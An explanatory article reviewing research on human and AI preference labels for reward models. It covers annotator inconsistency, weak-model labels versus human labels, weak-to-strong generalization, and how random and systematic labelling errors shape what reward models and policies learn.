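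On these pairs, when one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. This is compatible with the finding by Wedgwood and colleagues that newer judges favour refusals more than people do, because a judge can usually prefer compliance and still prefer it less often than people do. Between two refusals, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while one that flatly stated it could not comply won 22%.

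For ambiguous requests, an AI judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.9 to responses that asked for clarification. The judge would therefore mark down a chatbot whose developers want it to ask such questions. Part of the reason may be that the judge scores one reply at a time, while the benefit of a clarifying question comes in the next reply.

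### Labels with no preference behind them

All these explanations assume that the labeller had a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question that assumption, drawing on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion and to answer only out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work in psychology found that people often construct a preference on the spot, so they may choose differently depending on whether they read "90% survive" or "10% die".

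Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labellers probably have real preferences when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about questions of harm, politics or emotional support, where developers most want to know what people value.

To look for non-attitudes, the researchers searched PRISM for people who had scored nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart, and found 136 cases. In 70 of these the replies were different, so the person may have liked one more. The strictest set contained 44 cases with the same prompt, reply and model, and an average difference of 35 points. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, and attributed four to failures such as not reading the reply and one to a real but unsettled view. In one case of constructed preference, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role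 model at 87 and at 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the other.

This classification depends heavily on the content of the exchange. The researchers classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, because they could think of no preference that someone might have about them. Since they selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, the 57% they called non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in preference data.

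### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper analyses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The remaining annotators rated prompts 13 points higher on average than the removed annotators did.

For this result, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency without asking anyone the same question twice. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, and treated people above the median as inconsistent.

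By this measure, someone who gives 90 to every privacy prompt is more consistent than someone who gives 20 to a question about how a school records grades and 80 to a request for pupils' personal details, even though the second person's ratings may be more considered. The filter may therefore remove people who draw distinctions within a theme, as well as people with no opinion. That could also explain why the people it removed were more lenient, since they didn't treat everything in a sensitive theme as harmful.

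The size of the effect is also unclear. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent people voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%. The published 18.6% may combine the two counts, which together come to almost 19%. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

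### Absent or only weak?

Even a person who contradicts themselves on the same question may still have a preference. Suppose a labeller leans towards one of two poems and picks it 75% of the time. Asked twice, they will contradict themselves with probability

2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%

A rater with no preference between two responses will pick each one 50% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that picking one of them 75% of the time reflects a real preference, which can be worth training on. They also acknowledge that a rater with no preference and a rater with a very unstable one can produce identical ratings.

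Reliably telling the person who leans 75% from the person with no preference would take roughly 100 repeats. The least demanding check that the paper recommends repeats at least 15–20 items per annotator. With 20 repeats, the person who leans 75% would contradict themselves about 7.5 times and the person with no preference about 10 times, but chance alone typically moves either count by about two.

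For training, the distinction often matters less than it seems. If 60 people have a real preference and split 40 to 20 in favour of A, while another 40 choose at random, the total is about 60 to 40. A still wins, but the score difference in a Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 0.69 to 0.41. People without a preference can change the winner when they all rely on the same cue. If those 40 all choose the longer response, and that is B, B wins 60 to 40.

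PluriHarms contains one example of inconsistent ratings that cancel out and one of inconsistent ratings that produce a bias. In the first, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two differently worded versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, but the average moved by only one point. In the second, a similar share (24%) changed their rating by that much between two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the average fell by 15 points.

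Consistent labels don't prove that a labeller has a preference about quality. A labeller who always picks the longer response without reading it would give the same answer every time a pair was repeated.

People can also contradict themselves when the format changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's crowd-worker data. The students scored each response separately and, at another time, chose between the same two responses. Their choices, with ties allowed, matched their own scores on 60% of pairs, while two different students' choices matched each other on 59%. Changing the format altered the label about as often as changing the person did. However, most of the mismatches between formats involved a tie, and the two formats gave opposite winners on only 12% of all pairs.

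Few pairs were highly contested in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. The same result could also occur if students' answers vary from one attempt to the next, and ruling this out would require students to repeat the task in the same format.

### The same qualities, weighed differently

If a difference of taste is real, we should be able to say what the two sides value differently. Cao and colleagues had 21 AI judges compare responses on 87 qualities, then looked at 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges had gone against the majority. On these pairs, two judges agreed on the overall winner 49.8% of the time, but on an individual quality 84.3% of the time.

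The low figure comes from the selection. When 21 judges split 14 to 7, two judges picked at random agree 53% of the time, and they agree 48% of the time when the split is 11 to 10. The 84.3% is the informative figure. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 cases, agreeing on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of questions about qualities.

Cao and colleagues also estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality from its overall choices. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from separate halves of the data, so they are unlikely to be noise.

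Judges who chose different winners generally agreed about the responses' qualities, but less so about correctness and factual accuracy. They agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66% of the time, compared with 92% for which response was more harmful. When judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one of them is usually mistaken, so describing the disagreement as a difference in priorities would hide the error.

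The 84.3% figure also makes the agreement look broader than it is, because it counts only the 19% of possible comparisons where neither judge's answer changed when the order was swapped. The overall choices were not filtered this way. When the researchers used a single reading of each quality across the full collection, judges agreed on 76.5% of qualities and 76.7% of overall winners, so the gap between the two disappeared. Agreement was still a little higher, at 81%, on the 20 qualities that judges assessed most reliably. For the human cases, the researchers also chose which two or three qualities to ask about.

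Judges therefore seem to notice the same obvious differences but weigh them differently, while their answers about subtler qualities are noisy. A weighting can be wrong for some purposes. Putting empathy above correctness may suit a message about grief, but not a question about a medicine's dose.

### Can written principles settle it?

A developer could try to settle these priorities by writing them down, as Anthropic did with its constitution. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tested how much a list of principles leaves to the labeller's judgement. They had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

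The principles conflicted on about 15–20% of pairs, so the labeller had to decide which mattered more. On others, no principle favoured either response. On the remaining pairs, at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it. Human labels went against this consensus on 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, which is too strong. A single principle is enough for a consensus, even if the other 20 favour neither response, and a labeller may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-4o's own preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, mainly because the consensus was built from its own judgements.

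When principles conflicted, people and models had different priorities. The human annotators of Anthropic's data most often prioritised rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mostly ranked support for democracy, human rights and non-Western views highest. GPT-4o ordered 35% of pairs of principles differently from the human labels, compared with 14% and 21% for two reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on those labels. People and an AI judge could therefore agree on every principle in a constitution and still produce different labels.

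### Majority opinion or the full spread?

An AI judge could report how opinion divides instead of naming a winner, but it would have to predict where people disagree. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested this with 2,000 Reddit comments, each of which three to five people had labelled with emotions such as joy or annoyance. Four language models labelled every comment 40 times, at several randomness settings. The researchers compared the variation in the models' answers with the disagreement among the people.

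The correlation was only 0.20–0.24, compared with 0.47 for a smaller model that the developers had trained on human labels from the same dataset. The smaller model's spread of labels was also closer to people's, at a distance of 0.30 compared with 0.45–0.59 for the four language models, where 0 means identical. Training on human labels from the same task therefore gave the smaller model some information about human disagreement that the general models did not show in their labels.

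These labels describe emotions rather than preferences, and all four language models were small, such as GPT-5.4-mini. Three to five votes give only a rough estimate of how divided people are, which lowers any correlation. Asking one model the same question 40 times is also a poor substitute for asking 40 people.

Disagreement between different models may be a better guide, since the texts that divided the models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also tended to divide careful human readers. Clarifying a vague set of instructions in that study increased agreement among people and between people and models, so some of the original disagreement came from different readings of the question. But a panel of models can still understate how divided people are, as in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, where the models tended to agree with one another more than the students did.

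### Is one label per pair enough?

Most preference datasets reduce each pair to one label, and there are good reasons to do so. Suppose 70% of people always prefer the longer response and 30% always prefer the shorter one. If a randomly chosen person labels each pair, about 30% of the labels will favour the shorter response, matching the minority's share of the population. Taking the majority vote of three people reduces that share to 22%, and of five people to 16%, so collecting more opinions and keeping only the winner makes the minority less visible. Single labels also cover more prompts for the same money. And when a chatbot has no information about the user, the answer most people prefer is a sensible default.

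The minority's preference can still disappear later in training. As with the two goldfish poems, a policy that maximises the reward can produce the majority's choice almost every time, even when the split is 70–30, so people who want short answers would hardly ever get one. Keeping every vote in the dataset would not prevent this, because the policy would still be maximising a single average score.

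A developer also can't tell from single labels whether a consistent minority exists. The same 70–30 split would appear if every annotator chose the longer response 70% of the time. In that case, nobody would consistently lose out, and one label per pair would be a fair summary. To distinguish the two cases, the developer needs repeated labels from the same identifiable people, at least on a sample of the data.

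How much a consistent minority loses also depends on the subject. Someone who dislikes long answers can ask for a shorter one, but if the chatbot refuses a reasonable question because most labellers considered it unsafe, the user may have no way to get an answer. So a single label leaves out information that developers need, especially for refusals.

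## Can a weak model's labels be as good as human labels?

On public crowd-worker data, policies trained on labels from a small trained model are about as good as those trained on the workers' own labels. There is little evidence that the small model's labels are better, though some researchers suggest they are. On at least one dataset with several annotators per pair, human labels have a clear advantage.

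### Replacing the human labels

Tao and Li compared the two kinds of labels directly in 2024. They trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on part of Anthropic's crowd-worker data and had it label the rest. They then trained two copies of a larger model, the student, on the remaining pairs, one with the weak model's labels and one with the original human labels. Each copy first learned to imitate the responses its labels marked as better (supervised fine-tuning) and then went through DPO.

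A gold reward model, which stands in for true quality, scored the students' answers to test prompts. The scores have no natural unit, but the smaller student in the table scored about 2.2 before any of this training.

| Source of labels | OPT-1.3B student | Mistral-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

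Weak labels also matched or beat human labels for OPT students of up to 13 billion parameters. Even when the weak model learned from a sixteenth of the data, the student scored close to one trained on human labels.

There is better evidence that weak labels match human labels than that they beat them. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data, the weak labels averaged 4.81 and the human labels 4.67. The variances were 0.12 and 0.14, so scores typically moved by about 0.36 from one split to another, more than twice the difference between the averages. GPT-4 also compared the two policies' answers for five different students, and the win rates were all close to 50%. Each comparison used 100 prompts, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

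Larger labellers did not help much. Labels from OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, trained on the same human labels, gave nearly the same results as labels from OPT-125M. GPT-4, which received a prompt but no training on this data, sometimes did worse. OPT-125M and the reward model that scored the results had both learned what these particular crowd workers liked, so the results don't mean that OPT-125M is a better judge of quality than GPT-4.

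### The pairs they disagreed on

The weak model's labels matched the human labels on 60.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Tao and Li explain the weak model's success by arguing that the human labels were flawed too. Where the two disagreed, the gold reward model scored the weak model's choice higher 44.3% of the time, and Tao and Li conclude that weak models can sometimes surpass human judgement.

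But the gold reward model agreed with the human labels on the other 55.7% of disputed pairs. In 1,000 pairs, the weak model and people would disagree on about 394. Judged by the gold reward model, replacing the human labels with weak ones would correct about 175 labels and make about 219 wrong. GPT-4 preferred the weak model's choice only 46% of the time.

The size of the mistakes matters as well as their number. For any set of labels, the average margin is the gold reward of the response labelled better minus that of the other response. Where people and the weak model agreed, the margin was 2.27. On disputed pairs, the human choice was ahead by an average of 0.36. The overall margins follow from these two figures:

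human labels: 0.606 × 2.27 + 0.394 × 0.36 = 1.52

weak labels: 0.606 × 2.27 − 0.394 × 0.36 = 1.23

The weak labels therefore kept about 81% of the human margin, although they matched only 61% of the human labels. If the weak model's errors had been random, the human choice would have led by about 1.52 on disputed pairs, the same as across all pairs. The weak labels' overall margin would then have fallen to 0.32.

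Tao and Li take this as a sign that the weak model errs mainly when two responses are close in quality. A small average margin doesn't prove that, because large differences in opposite directions could also produce one. They give scores for four disputed pairs. In one, about pacemakers, the responses are nearly level at 11.99 and 11.76. In another, the weak model's choice leads by 3.57, more than the average margin on undisputed pairs.

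That second pair answers a question about which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The weak model chose a response that guessed kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The crowd worker chose one that only asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. Most users would probably prefer the list. But scoring one reply at a time undervalues clarifying questions, so the gap of 3.57 may exaggerate the worker's mistake.

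A better test of closeness is whether a judge's answer changes when the same comparison is repeated. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 ten times which response was better, for each of 100 disputed pairs and 100 undisputed ones. On average, its more common answer took 84% of the votes on undisputed pairs and 66% on disputed ones. The figure for disputed pairs is close to chance, since the more common side in ten fair coin flips comes up 62% of the time on average. If GPT-4 always gave the same answer on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, these results would mean it was consistent on about 58% of the undisputed pairs and 10% of the disputed ones.

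One response can still be better when GPT-4 doesn't consistently prefer either. In one disputed pair, GPT-4 picked each response five times, but the human label looks right. The user, who is planning to snorkel, asks why anyone would wear a life jacket, since it stops people from going underwater. The weak model chose a response claiming that a life jacket helps you float but isn't supposed to stop you from going under, which is wrong and doesn't answer the question. The crowd worker chose a response that does answer it, by saying that beginners may feel more comfortable wearing one.

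### A gold reward model trained on the same data

The gold reward model was trained partly on the Anthropic data from the experiment, so it is not an independent check on these labels. Its developer, Ray2333, lists that data among eight training datasets in *reward model Mistral 7B instruct Unified Feedback*. Tao and Li got similar results with two other gold reward models, but these have the same problem. OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* lists the Anthropic data as one of four sources for the first, and the developer weqweasdas trained the second on a mixture that includes the helpfulness half of that data.

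This overlap could favour either set of labels. The weak model and the gold reward model both learned the average preferences of the same crowd. If one worker preferred an unusual response for a good reason, both models would probably rate the other response higher, and the worker's label would count as a mistake under the gold reward model. But the gold reward model may have trained on some of the human labels it was later used to check, which would make it agree with the human labels too often.

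The gold reward models are also far from perfect predictors of human choices. OpenAssistant reports that its model matches the human label on 69% of Anthropic pairs held back from training. A gold reward therefore measures how well a response fits the preferences the reward model has learned, and small differences in it are weak evidence of whether people would prefer one policy to another.

### Why contradicting people still helped

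One of Tao and Li's results seems to show that the weak model was right where it disagreed with people. They trained a student only on the weak labels that contradicted the human ones, and its gold reward still rose by 1.79, compared with 2.61 for the student trained on all the weak labels.

Supervised fine-tuning could explain part of this rise. Before training, the student was a language model that had learned only to continue text. Imitating almost any sensible reply would teach it what an answer looks like, even if a slightly better reply was available. When Tao and Li skipped supervised fine-tuning, the score fell from 4.84 to 3.83 with weak labels and from 4.63 to 3.77 with human labels.

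But fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Tao and Li picked the same number of pairs at random and reversed the human labels. A student trained only on those pairs scored 0.69 points below the untrained model. That was about 2.5 points lower than the student trained on the weak model's disputed labels, even though every label contradicted the human one in both cases.

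The student probably learned different things from the two sets of labels. Randomly reversed human labels train it to prefer whatever people generally dislike. The weak model's disputed labels follow its scoring rule, which agrees with people more often than not. For example, if the weak model usually scores a direct answer above a clarifying question, the student can learn that preference from the vegetable pair even though the crowd worker disagreed. It can then apply the rule to other prompts, where the rule may often be right. The experiment therefore suggests that the weak model had learned something useful, but not that its label was better on each disputed pair.

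### A replication with newer models

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison with OPT models and the newer Qwen2.5 family. In the Qwen experiments, a model with 500 million parameters labelled data for students with 1.5 to 14 billion. A reward model then scored each student's responses against those from the same fine-tuned model before preference training. The table shows how often the student's response scored higher, averaged over four student sizes. A rate of 50% would mean that preference training had made no difference.

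| Student family and task | Human labels | Weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, dialogue | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5, dialogue | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| OPT, summaries | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5, summaries | 58.1% | 58.7% |

The two kinds of label again performed about equally well in three of the four rows. For OPT students writing summaries, though, human labels did better at every student size. Tao and Li had found the opposite using the same student sizes, source of summaries and gold reward model.

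The human and weak columns aren't quite comparable. Each student began by imitating the responses its own labels favoured, so the columns seem to measure improvement from different starting points. If human labels gave a student a better start, that student would have less room to improve.

When Afzali and colleagues trained small models with Tao and Li's method on the combined Anthropic data, the models' labels matched human labels on only about 52% of pairs, compared with 60.6% in the original study. Yet the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on such labels beat the model it started from 81% of the time, compared with 79% for the student trained on human labels.

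Random labels could not have produced that improvement, because they would push the student in no consistent direction. The weak labels must have followed some pattern that the reward model scored highly but that hardly predicted the workers' choices. That pattern could be length. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers preferred the longer response in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 43% of its harmlessness pairs. A labeller that always chose the longer response would therefore match people on about 51% of an even mix of the two. This is only a guess, but if a feature like length is responsible, a high score does not show that the weak labels were good.

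### Close and clear-cut pairs

Afzali and colleagues also built a better labeller by training the small model as an ordinary reward model. It matched the human label on about 64% of the combined Anthropic pairs. The difference between its scores for two responses gives a measure of confidence in the label.

They then kept only the 30% of pairs it was most confident about. The figures below are averages for the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and the two combined.

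| Student | Human labels, all pairs | Weak labels, all pairs | Weak labels, most confident 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 65.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 60.8% | 66.9% |

Afzali and colleagues conclude that a weak model's confident labels are more effective than a full set of human labels. But the two sets differ in both who labelled the pairs and which pairs were labelled. A fairer test would compare the weak model's confident labels with human labels on the same pairs.

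Tao and Li's results suggest that the choice of pairs could explain much of the gain. They trained a student on only the pairs where the weak model and people agreed, so the two sets of labels were identical. It scored 4.78, compared with 4.63 when trained on all the human labels and 4.57 when trained on a random sample of human labels as large as the agreed set. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that students learn more from clear-cut pairs than from close ones. If so, a weak model could help choose pairs even when people supply the labels.

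The baseline for human labels is also uncertain. The OPT-1.3B student trained on human labels scores 64.4% on the combined data in the experiment with confident pairs, but 71.5% in the comparison of student sizes, where the set-up appears to be the same. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two figures are 61.8% and 71.1%. Measured against the higher baselines, training on the most confident 30% of weak labels would score about four points lower than human labels with OPT and about the same with Qwen. All these results come from single runs, and the differences of seven to nine points between similar runs are larger than most of the effects the paper reports.

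A cut-off of 30% is also arbitrary, so Afzali and colleagues prefer to keep every pair and weight it by confidence. If P is the probability that the labeller gives to its own choice, then

weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

The method weights each pair by the labeller's confidence, giving 0 to a 50% choice, 0.5 to a 75% choice and 1 to a certain choice. With a labeller trained on 30% of the human labels, it beat training on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons. The uncertainty about the baselines applies here too, but the method makes sense because a mistake on a pair the labeller found close has less effect on training.

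A larger labeller would probably not be much more accurate on this kind of data. Increasing the Qwen labeller from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised its agreement with people from 62.5% to 65.7%, averaged over helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries. Even the 52-billion-parameter reward model in Sharma and colleagues' study failed to predict nearly three in ten of the crowd workers' choices on helpfulness. Many of those choices are probably close to arbitrary, which limits how far a large labeller can outperform a tiny one.

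### Why OpenAI found a gap

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models in place of the people. They trained a small teacher model on correct labels, then used it to label new data for training a much larger student model. They also trained a second copy of the student on correct labels to measure how well it could perform with good supervision.

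They measured the student's progress as the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

Suppose a teacher model is 60% accurate and its student would reach 75% with correct labels. If the student reaches 61.5% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 10% of the gap. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half the gap with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. For reward models trained on ChatGPT's comparison data, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

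Tao and Li argue that the two studies' results differ because they measure different things. Burns and colleagues tested how often a reward model predicted held-out human labels, but did not train policies with it. Tao and Li scored the text that policies generated, and consider accuracy on human labels a questionable measure because the labels are noisy.

Random noise in the test labels can't explain the gap, however. If a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, every difference between two accuracies would shrink to 60% of its real size. The formula's numerator and denominator would shrink equally, so the share recovered would stay the same. But a student trained on human labels can also learn the labellers' systematic quirks and get credit for predicting them, while a student trained on a weak model's labels has less chance to learn them. Part of OpenAI's gap may therefore come from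 predicting quirks better rather than judging quality better.

The data also matters. Le and colleagues ran the same kind of test in 2026 on public datasets, using students with 8 billion parameters and teachers with 1 billion (Llama) or 1.7 billion (Qwen3). The table gives accuracy against each dataset's own labels, which come from people in the first two datasets and from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback.

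| Dataset | Models | Teacher | Student, teacher's labels | Student, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | Llama 3 | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| | Qwen3 | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama 3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| | Qwen3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| | Qwen3 | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |

On Anthropic's data, weak labels were as good as human ones even by the measure Tao and Li criticise. On HelpSteer3, where several annotators graded each pair, students scored three to seven points lower with weak labels than with human ones. More careful human labels may contain more information that a weak teacher fails to pass on. The smaller amount of data could also have contributed, since HelpSteer3 had fewer than 9,000 pairs for the teacher to label and the Anthropic set had nearly 58,000.

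The students also differed in their earlier training. OpenAI's students were raw language models, while the Llama student had already been trained to follow instructions and may have needed less help to recognise a good answer. Burns and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they first trained their students to reproduce the responses in the comparison data, both good and bad, the share of the gap recovered rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment raised it to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

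Testing a reward model only on familiar data can also overstate how good it is. Across all their datasets, Le and colleagues found that students trained on a weak model's labels were only about one point less accurate than students trained on the original labels. When they tested the weakly trained students on a new dataset, accuracy was 6.4 points lower than for a student trained on that dataset's own labels. Only 1.2 points of that gap came from the weak labels, and the other 5.2 came from the change of dataset.

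### Does the student copy its teacher's mistakes?

A student model that learns its teacher's labels perfectly should also reproduce the teacher's mistakes. It can do better than the teacher only if it fails to learn some of those mistakes. This is possible because the student starts with more knowledge than the teacher, and a rule such as "prefer the more helpful answer" may be easier to learn than the teacher's scattered errors.

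Burns and colleagues found that students partly copied their teachers' errors. The students often agreed with the teacher on a larger share of examples than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10%. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had gone through the data once, as it began to fit the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, also warns against training for too long on weak labels.

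Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorise them. This fits Tao and Li's finding that weak labels can train a much larger policy, but their own check for copying is weak. They measured how closely each model's answers resembled the responses that people had preferred, then compared the models' scores prompt by prompt. The scores of the student trained on weak labels were closer to those of the student trained on human labels (R² = 0.58) than to those of the weak model (R² = 0.49), where 1 would be a perfect match. But both students were trained from the same larger model, so they would probably write similar answers whatever labels they received. The test also doesn't measure errors separately.

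Some training methods discourage the student from copying its teacher. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher disagrees. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Le and colleagues instead penalised the student when its internal representations drifted too far from those it had before training. On familiar data, weakly taught students then performed as well, on average, as those trained on the original labels.

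Copying the teacher's mistakes may be a bigger problem when the teachers are people. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it may predict human mistakes very well, but it is unlikely to be good at predicting a smaller model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their experiments could make the problem look easier than it will be when people supervise models more capable than themselves.

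## How do labelling errors change what a reward model learns?

Random labelling errors shrink the differences between a reward model's scores but rarely change which response scores higher. Errors that consistently favour some feature, such as length or flattery, teach the reward model to score that feature higher. Policy training can then turn a slight preference for that feature into a strong tendency to produce it.

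### Random errors shrink the differences

Suppose 80% of careful labellers would choose poem A over poem B, but a software fault flips a share e of the labels at random. A label favours A if the fault spares a vote for A or flips a vote for B, so

P(label favours A) = 0.8 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × e

If e is 0.2, this gives 0.68. The Bradley–Terry score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. For any true probability p, the lead over an even split shrinks in the same proportion:

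P(label favours A) − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, the preferred response, A, stays ahead as long as e is below 0.5. The main drawback is that the dataset must be larger. When e is 0.2, A's lead in the labels shrinks to 60% of its true size, so distinguishing it from chance takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. The score differences the reward model learns also shrink, and they shrink proportionally more for clear-cut pairs than for close ones. A difference of 3 becomes 1.2, while a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.06, so the reward model understates how bad a terrible response is.

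A developer who knows the error rate can undo this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected DPO loss:

corrected loss = [ (1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2e)

On average, the subtraction cancels the contribution of the flipped labels. At e = 0.5, the labels carry no information about the true preferences, and the formula divides by zero. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, but a dataset with one label per pair isn't enough to estimate its own error rate.

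A labeller's habit of favouring the first response can also act as random error. Suppose a labeller errs on 10% of pairs when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second. If the order is random, the overall error rate is 20%, and a reward model that isn't given the order cannot learn the habit. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that unequal error rates of this kind are equivalent to a single rate for training purposes.

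### Systematic errors become part of the score

Now suppose labellers choose as if rhyme made a poem better by an amount b. If only A rhymes, then

P(label favours A) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + b )

Suppose A is worse than B by 0.5 but gets a bonus of 1. Labellers then choose A 62% of the time, instead of 38% without the bonus. Flipping 20% of the labels at random would raise that 38% only to 43%, so A would still lose.

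A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by adding 1 to the score of every poem that rhymes, so a good fit does not reveal the error. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training brings the model's predicted probabilities as close as possible to the probabilities in the labels. If some set of scores reproduces those probabilities exactly, training recovers those scores given enough data. More labels therefore make the estimate of the bonus more precise but do not remove the bonus, as with the stressed labellers Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine. This holds even if labellers make their mistakes independently.

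Some consistent errors do little harm because they don't favour any kind of response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded labels, which record how much better one response is than the other. Shifting the labels consistently along the scale left accuracy on RewardBench between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Random labels did more damage, reducing accuracy to 80.4% when they made up a quarter of the data and 75.7% when they made up half. Increasing their share from a quarter to half lowered accuracy on reasoning by 10 points and on safety by less than one, so random errors did the most harm where the right choice was already hard to learn.

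### Policy training enlarges a small bonus

A reward bonus for a feature multiplies the relative odds of responses with that feature by exp(bonus/β) in the ideal policy, where β is the penalty weight. If β is 0.1 and the bonus is 0.2, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. This bonus would turn an even split in the labels into 55 to 45, but it would raise the policy's chance of writing a response with the feature from 50% to 88%, if the responses were otherwise equally good. A feature that started in 10% of responses would end up in 45%.

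Random errors, by contrast, shrink the differences between scores, so the scores move the policy less. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. A developer can therefore lower β to make up for the shrinkage, but this also strengthens any bonus in the scores.

### Experiments with known error rates

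Labellers make more mistakes on close or ambiguous pairs, so flipping every label with equal probability is only a rough model of their errors, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) stresses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, simulated labellers who err more on close pairs. They used a gold reward model to label 40,000 pairs, made mistakes more likely when its two scores were close, and varied the overall error rate from 5% to 38%. They then trained small reward models on these labels. Each chose the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the gold reward model scored the choice. This procedure, called best-of-N, shows what a reward model would encourage and takes less compute than training a policy.

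Bradley–Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, simple classifiers did better. A classifier takes a single response, without the one it was compared with, and predicts whether that response won.

This was an easy test. The simulated labellers followed the Bradley–Terry formula with every score difference multiplied by a constant, so even when 38% of the labels were wrong, they still favoured the right order on average. The same gold reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so the test included no systematic error.

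Sun and colleagues found that reward models improved when the labeller compared responses to different prompts, because the differences in quality were larger and mistakes rarer. A gold reward model can make such comparisons easily, but a person would struggle to say whether a poem is better than an answer to a tax question.

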